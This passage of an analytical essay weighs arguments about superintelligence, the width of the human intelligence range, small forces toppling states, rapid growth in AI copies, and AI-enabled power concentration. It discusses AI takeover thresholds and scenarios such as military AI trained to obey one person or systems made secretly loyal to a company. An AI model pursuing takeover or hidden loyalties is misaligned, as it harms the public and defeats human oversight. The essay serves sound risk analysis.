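He also argues that a mind could be much smarter than Einstein. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over how to share the meat, and using them for physics is a makeshift. People have trillions of synapses but need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. If an important insight takes five minutes, someone awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month, and nobody comes close to that. The minds he places on the right of the line, such as a brain the size of a planet, come from science fiction, which he admits is not evidence.

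The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far to the right. Neither man could show that the other was wrong, because the line has no unit and distance along it could mean at least three things.

| Meaning of distance | Unit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in brain design | None | All healthy human brains have the same main parts |
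| Difference in performance | Ratings, counts or times on a single task | About 2,000 Elo points between a beginner and Carlsen |
| Effort needed to build a machine that crosses the gap | Years, money or computing power | 49 years for chess, three for recognising objects in photographs |

Yudkowsky meant the first, distance "in the space of brain designs". Counting genetic differences wouldn't give a unit for that distance, since changing one letter of DNA can have no effect or can kill.

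### How wide the human range is

AI Impacts replies that the human range is wide when measured by performance on tasks people care about. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile.

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) compares the range of human skill at chess with the gap between an amateur and a program that moves at random. The best and worst players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while an amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points above the random program. On those figures, the human range is between 0.7 and 5 times as wide as the gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because it relies on guesses from a chess forum.

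A supporter of Yudkowsky could answer that much of the range in chess, as in Go, comes from training and not from differences between brains. Wechsler found that traits that depend less on training have narrower ranges. The answer seems fair, but it also shows that the drawing is far from anything one can observe, because both sides can accept all the chess results and still disagree about where Einstein belongs in the drawing.

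AI Impacts adds that human variation is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a better mind. Children are born with new mutations, some of which impair thinking. Natural selection removes these, but new ones keep appearing, so every population includes people at many levels below the best a human brain could achieve. The width of this range depends on the mutation rate, the harm a typical mutation does and the strength of selection. None of these depends on whether a better design exists or how long engineers would need to find it.

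Breaking a random part usually makes a car slower, so a car park full of damaged cars would contain a wide range of top speeds, however easy or hard it was to improve the engine further. If the analogy holds for people, Yudkowsky can't infer from the similarity of human brains that AI will cross the human range quickly, and his critics can't infer from the wide range of human ability that it will cross slowly.

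### What language models added to the dispute

In 2025, after someone on Twitter called the drawing completely wrong, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein. But he pointed out that AI systems had spent less than 7% of the field's 75-year history, or about five years, crossing that distance. He also thought they had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, both released in 2024.

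Some participants in the debate that followed on the forum LessWrong remembered him and his colleagues predicting a much faster increase in capability. He had once defined a fast increase as one that takes weeks or hours, not years. Others thought the essay claimed only that we can infer little from familiar differences between people about how far capability can exceed the human range, and that it made no claim about speed. On that reading, language models have not yet tested the essay's claim.

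They also disagreed on what the models' progress implies about minds in general. One view was that models quickly reached a roughly human level because they learned from human writing, then slowed down because there is no comparable supply of superhuman writing. Critics replied that the length of the tasks models can complete has kept growing steadily. Another view was that models make up for mediocre reasoning with enormous knowledge. If so, a model could match a person on many tasks while still needing far more examples to learn a new one.

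The time AI takes to get from one level to another is the most useful of the three measures for this dispute, because years are easy to count. But counting them requires a date for when AI reached each level. There is no agreed date when AI passed the village idiot or Einstein, because a model might answer more physics questions correctly than Einstein could have and still fail at an errand the village idiot could run. The dates are much less arbitrary for a single game such as chess.

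### Whether intelligence brings power

Even a huge lead in intelligence might not give a machine power over people. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob is more powerful because he can use knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built over thousands of years.

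Grace thinks intelligence gives only a modest advantage among people in the same society. She estimates very roughly that an IQ of 130 goes with an extra $6,000 to $18,500 a year in income, and notes that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. She also notes that elephants don't rule gnats, despite being more intelligent. The Swedish records of chief executives support her claim about people.

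She applies the same reasoning to inventions. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and the arrival of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann didn't drastically shorten it. A machine somewhat smarter than a person should therefore make such a project easier, but we shouldn't expect it to replace the project. She makes an exception for problems that depend on the most able person. If the best mathematician can't prove a theorem, a million people of the same ability may not be able to either, so a machine slightly better than that mathematician could outdo all of humanity on it.

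In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider superintelligence an incoherent concept once one separates capability from power. They attribute human power to tools rather than raw intelligence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) outlines their alternative, in which people and organisations keep control of advanced AI and controlling it becomes a growing part of human work.

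Capability should be separated from power, as Dahl's distinction between resources and their use suggests. But the separation doesn't show that capability fails to produce power. Heat and pressure are different, for example, but heating a sealed tin raises the pressure inside.

The main reply to Grace is that small differences within one species don't limit how large the differences between kinds of mind can be. Suppose researchers had studied only chimpanzees and found that the cleverest ones got slightly more fruit and a slightly higher rank. They might conclude that intelligence brings little power, even though humans decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests. The register studies have the same limitation, because everyone in them has a human brain, has only one body, and needs sleep.

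Grace anticipates this reply and answers that the chess figures show people aren't nearly identical in ability. This answer is weak because a wide range of chess ratings still covers only human players. Her account of Alice and Bob is a better answer, since it implies that people dominate chimpanzees mostly because they share and accumulate knowledge. But AI systems can read much of that knowledge, and Grace herself guesses that they will be better than people at absorbing it and at coordinating.

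Her remaining doubts are about what people will allow AI systems to do. A system that can't own property, vote or keep its earnings is at a disadvantage however clever it is, and people may refuse to trust it with important jobs. If its owners collect the income from its work, they gain the power that the income brings.

Grace also asks how much room for improvement each task leaves. Twice as much ingenuity won't produce a fork that is twice as good. Weather is chaotic, so even a perfect forecaster might not predict it much further ahead than people can. How much room persuasion and military strategy leave is unknown, and both matter more for power than fork design does.

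This dispute is about how an actor's power depends on its capability when that capability is far beyond the best human's. Researchers have measured a small part of this relationship by comparing people's test scores with their income or the offices they hold. They have no common scale for extending it to machines, and the pattern among people doesn't determine how the relationship continues beyond the human range.

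### Small forces that defeated large ones

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has looked for historical cases in which a moderate advantage brought great power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with fewer than 200 men. Between 1510 and 1515, Afonso de Albuquerque took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with at most a few thousand men and gave Portugal control over much of the Indian Ocean's trade. All three had better ships and weapons than their opponents, as well as experience of earlier expeditions, and did not need to be far more intelligent.

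Smallpox may explain much of the Spanish success in the Americas. It struck the Aztec capital during the war and may have killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to a civil war shortly before Pizarro arrived. But disease can't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans.

Another objection is that Cortés had local allies. Tens of thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought alongside him, so counting only his Spaniards exaggerates how outnumbered he was. Kokotajlo's supporters can reply that winning allies is a skill, and that a capable AI system might have it too. But the allies would have helped Cortés far less if the Aztecs hadn't already made so many enemies.

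The choice of cases is a bigger problem, because other small expeditions failed. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513. If 3 of 100 such expeditions had conquered an empire, those three would be enough to show that a small force can win, but estimating the risk would require the 3% success rate. To calculate the real rate, historians would have to list every attempt, including the forgotten ones, and record each side's strength.

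Some modern coups have succeeded with even smaller forces. Rose Hadshar, in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, mentions 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten who carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. She argues that a coup can succeed if the plotters stop other people from coordinating against them. Each army unit may stay in its barracks because it believes the others will.

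The plotters' success therefore depends heavily on what everyone else believes. In Gabon, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba in the 1960s, but French troops reinstated him within days. These cases show that control of a state can change hands without a large gap in capability, so it is harder to predict the winner from such a gap. National power indices had the same difficulty when tested.

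### Many fast copies

An AI system could change the total amount of thinking in the world without having a superhuman IQ, because its owner can run many copies of it. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They report that the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell from $20 to $0.04 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in less than three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before.

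The number of human researchers, adjusted for their productivity, grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI's cognitive work is growing 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times faster. That ratio compares growth rates, not how much of the work humans and AI each do today.

Suppose AI systems do 1% as much research as people in the starting year, and their work can fully replace human work. The table shows total research effort if AI's research effort grows 25-fold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, or only 5-fold. Human effort in the starting year is set to 1.

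| Year | People | AI, growing 25-fold | Total | AI, growing 5-fold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.05 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 6.25 | 7.33 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 156 | 157 | 1.25 | 2.37 |

At the faster rate, the total rises by little more than a quarter in the first year but reaches about 157 times the original human effort by the third. At the slower rate, AI takes six years to reach the same level. If AI's starting share were 0.01% instead of 1%, the faster growth would make up the difference in less than a year and a half. The result therefore depends more on how long rapid growth continues than on AI's starting share.

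MacAskill and Moorhouse expect limits on electricity and other inputs to slow the growth of the largest training runs within about a decade. They still estimate that AI research effort could grow about a hundred-billion-fold over that decade, which averages just over tenfold a year. They give roughly even odds that AI systems will also improve their own software fast enough to make progress accelerate.

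More thinking doesn't produce proportionally more discoveries. If researchers spend 80% of a project thinking and 20% waiting for experiments, making the thinking 157 times faster makes the whole project only 4.9 times faster, and infinitely fast thinking would make it 5 times faster. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that a million copies of Einstein would spend much of their time on routine work or waiting for results. It leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be three times or a thousand times as productive as people at AI research.

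MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in drug development or particle physics than in mathematics. But a smarter researcher may need fewer experiments, which would shrink the 20% share that experiments take up. Even a fivefold speed-up would fit a century of progress into twenty years.

Copies are also most useful when a task divides into parts. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the game to show that one better mind can be worth a great many weaker ones. It is an equally good reason not to assume that many copies of a mediocre system add up to a better one. Faster thinking helps even with tasks that can't be divided, such as a proof where each step depends on the last. Companies can use extra computing power to run more copies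 or to make each copy think faster.

This argument has better measures than the one about Einstein, because we can count chips, prices and copies. But adding AI's work to people's, as the table does, requires an exchange rate between them. MacAskill and Moorhouse define AI as equal to human researchers in total when it contributes as much as doubling their number would. We can't check when that happens, because we can't observe the same world both with the AI and with twice as many researchers. The tenfold yearly fall in price is also based on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the cost of useful research could fall much less.

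Grace agrees that the total quantity matters. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. The growth rates suggest that AI could move through much of that range quickly, but they don't show where in it a takeover would become possible, or whether the systems would work for themselves or for their owners.

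### Power over other people

If the systems work for their owners, the owners could end up with more power than anyone has had before. Hadshar argues that power is still fairly widely distributed today, since no country has more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. The country figure is approximate, because the US share is slightly above a quarter at market exchange rates. For companies, she compares the $680 billion revenue of Walmart, the largest by that measure, with a world GDP of $110 trillion, which gives 0.6%. This overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes what Walmart pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each business adds. If suppliers receive three-quarters of the revenue, the comparable share is about 0.15%, which strengthens her point.

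She expects AI to weaken these limits mainly by replacing workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of large organisations have to persuade their workers that the work is at least acceptable, because workers can refuse, leak or strike. A leader with an AI workforce wouldn't have to do this. For example, officials could train military AI systems to obey one person instead of the law, or a company could secretly make systems loyal to itself before selling them to the army.

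About half of world GDP, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If AI took over most of this work and one company collected a tenth of that sum, that company would receive $5 trillion a year, more than seven times Walmart's revenue. But competition between AI companies would lower the price of the work, and customers would keep much of the $50 trillion as savings. The company could keep charging high prices only if its rivals had nothing nearly as good.

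Hadshar also considers whether one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need to start with more than half of world GDP, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading. If it started with half and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would have 99% of world GDP after about 20 years, or after about seven if it doubled every year. A lead of a few months in AI development would not be enough unless it became permanent.

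Hadshar lists the main objections herself. AI's abilities might level off, or its improvement of its own software might soon stall, so no developer gets far ahead. Governments could tax the gains and regulate the use of large AI workforces. People who have power now, including voters and journalists, have strong reasons to resist losing it if they can see what is happening. Would-be dictators might also hesitate to rely on systems that could turn against them. She replies that progress could be too fast for institutions to adapt, and that those with the best AI could hide what they are doing or mislead everyone else.

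Even a successful coup would not give the plotters control of the world. Hadshar notes that no institution today makes all the important decisions, not even the most powerful government. Someone who seized the US government would still have to overcome or persuade other nuclear powers.

Grace raises an objection to arguments about AI takeover that also applies here. Large corporations can already do things far beyond any individual's ability, and their goals differ from most people's, yet few people expect them to destroy the world. She suggests this may be partly because corporations are made of people, who can restrain them to some extent. If so, their record is weak evidence that a corporation staffed mostly by machines would be safe.

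GDP shares would not show whether a government had replaced its soldiers with machines. Two governments could each control a quarter of the world economy while one relied on a million soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and the other on a million machines that would obey it. Political scientists have scored countries by the size of the group whose support a ruler needs, but they infer that size from features such as how leaders are chosen. A country that replaced its army with machines but kept its constitution could therefore keep the same score.
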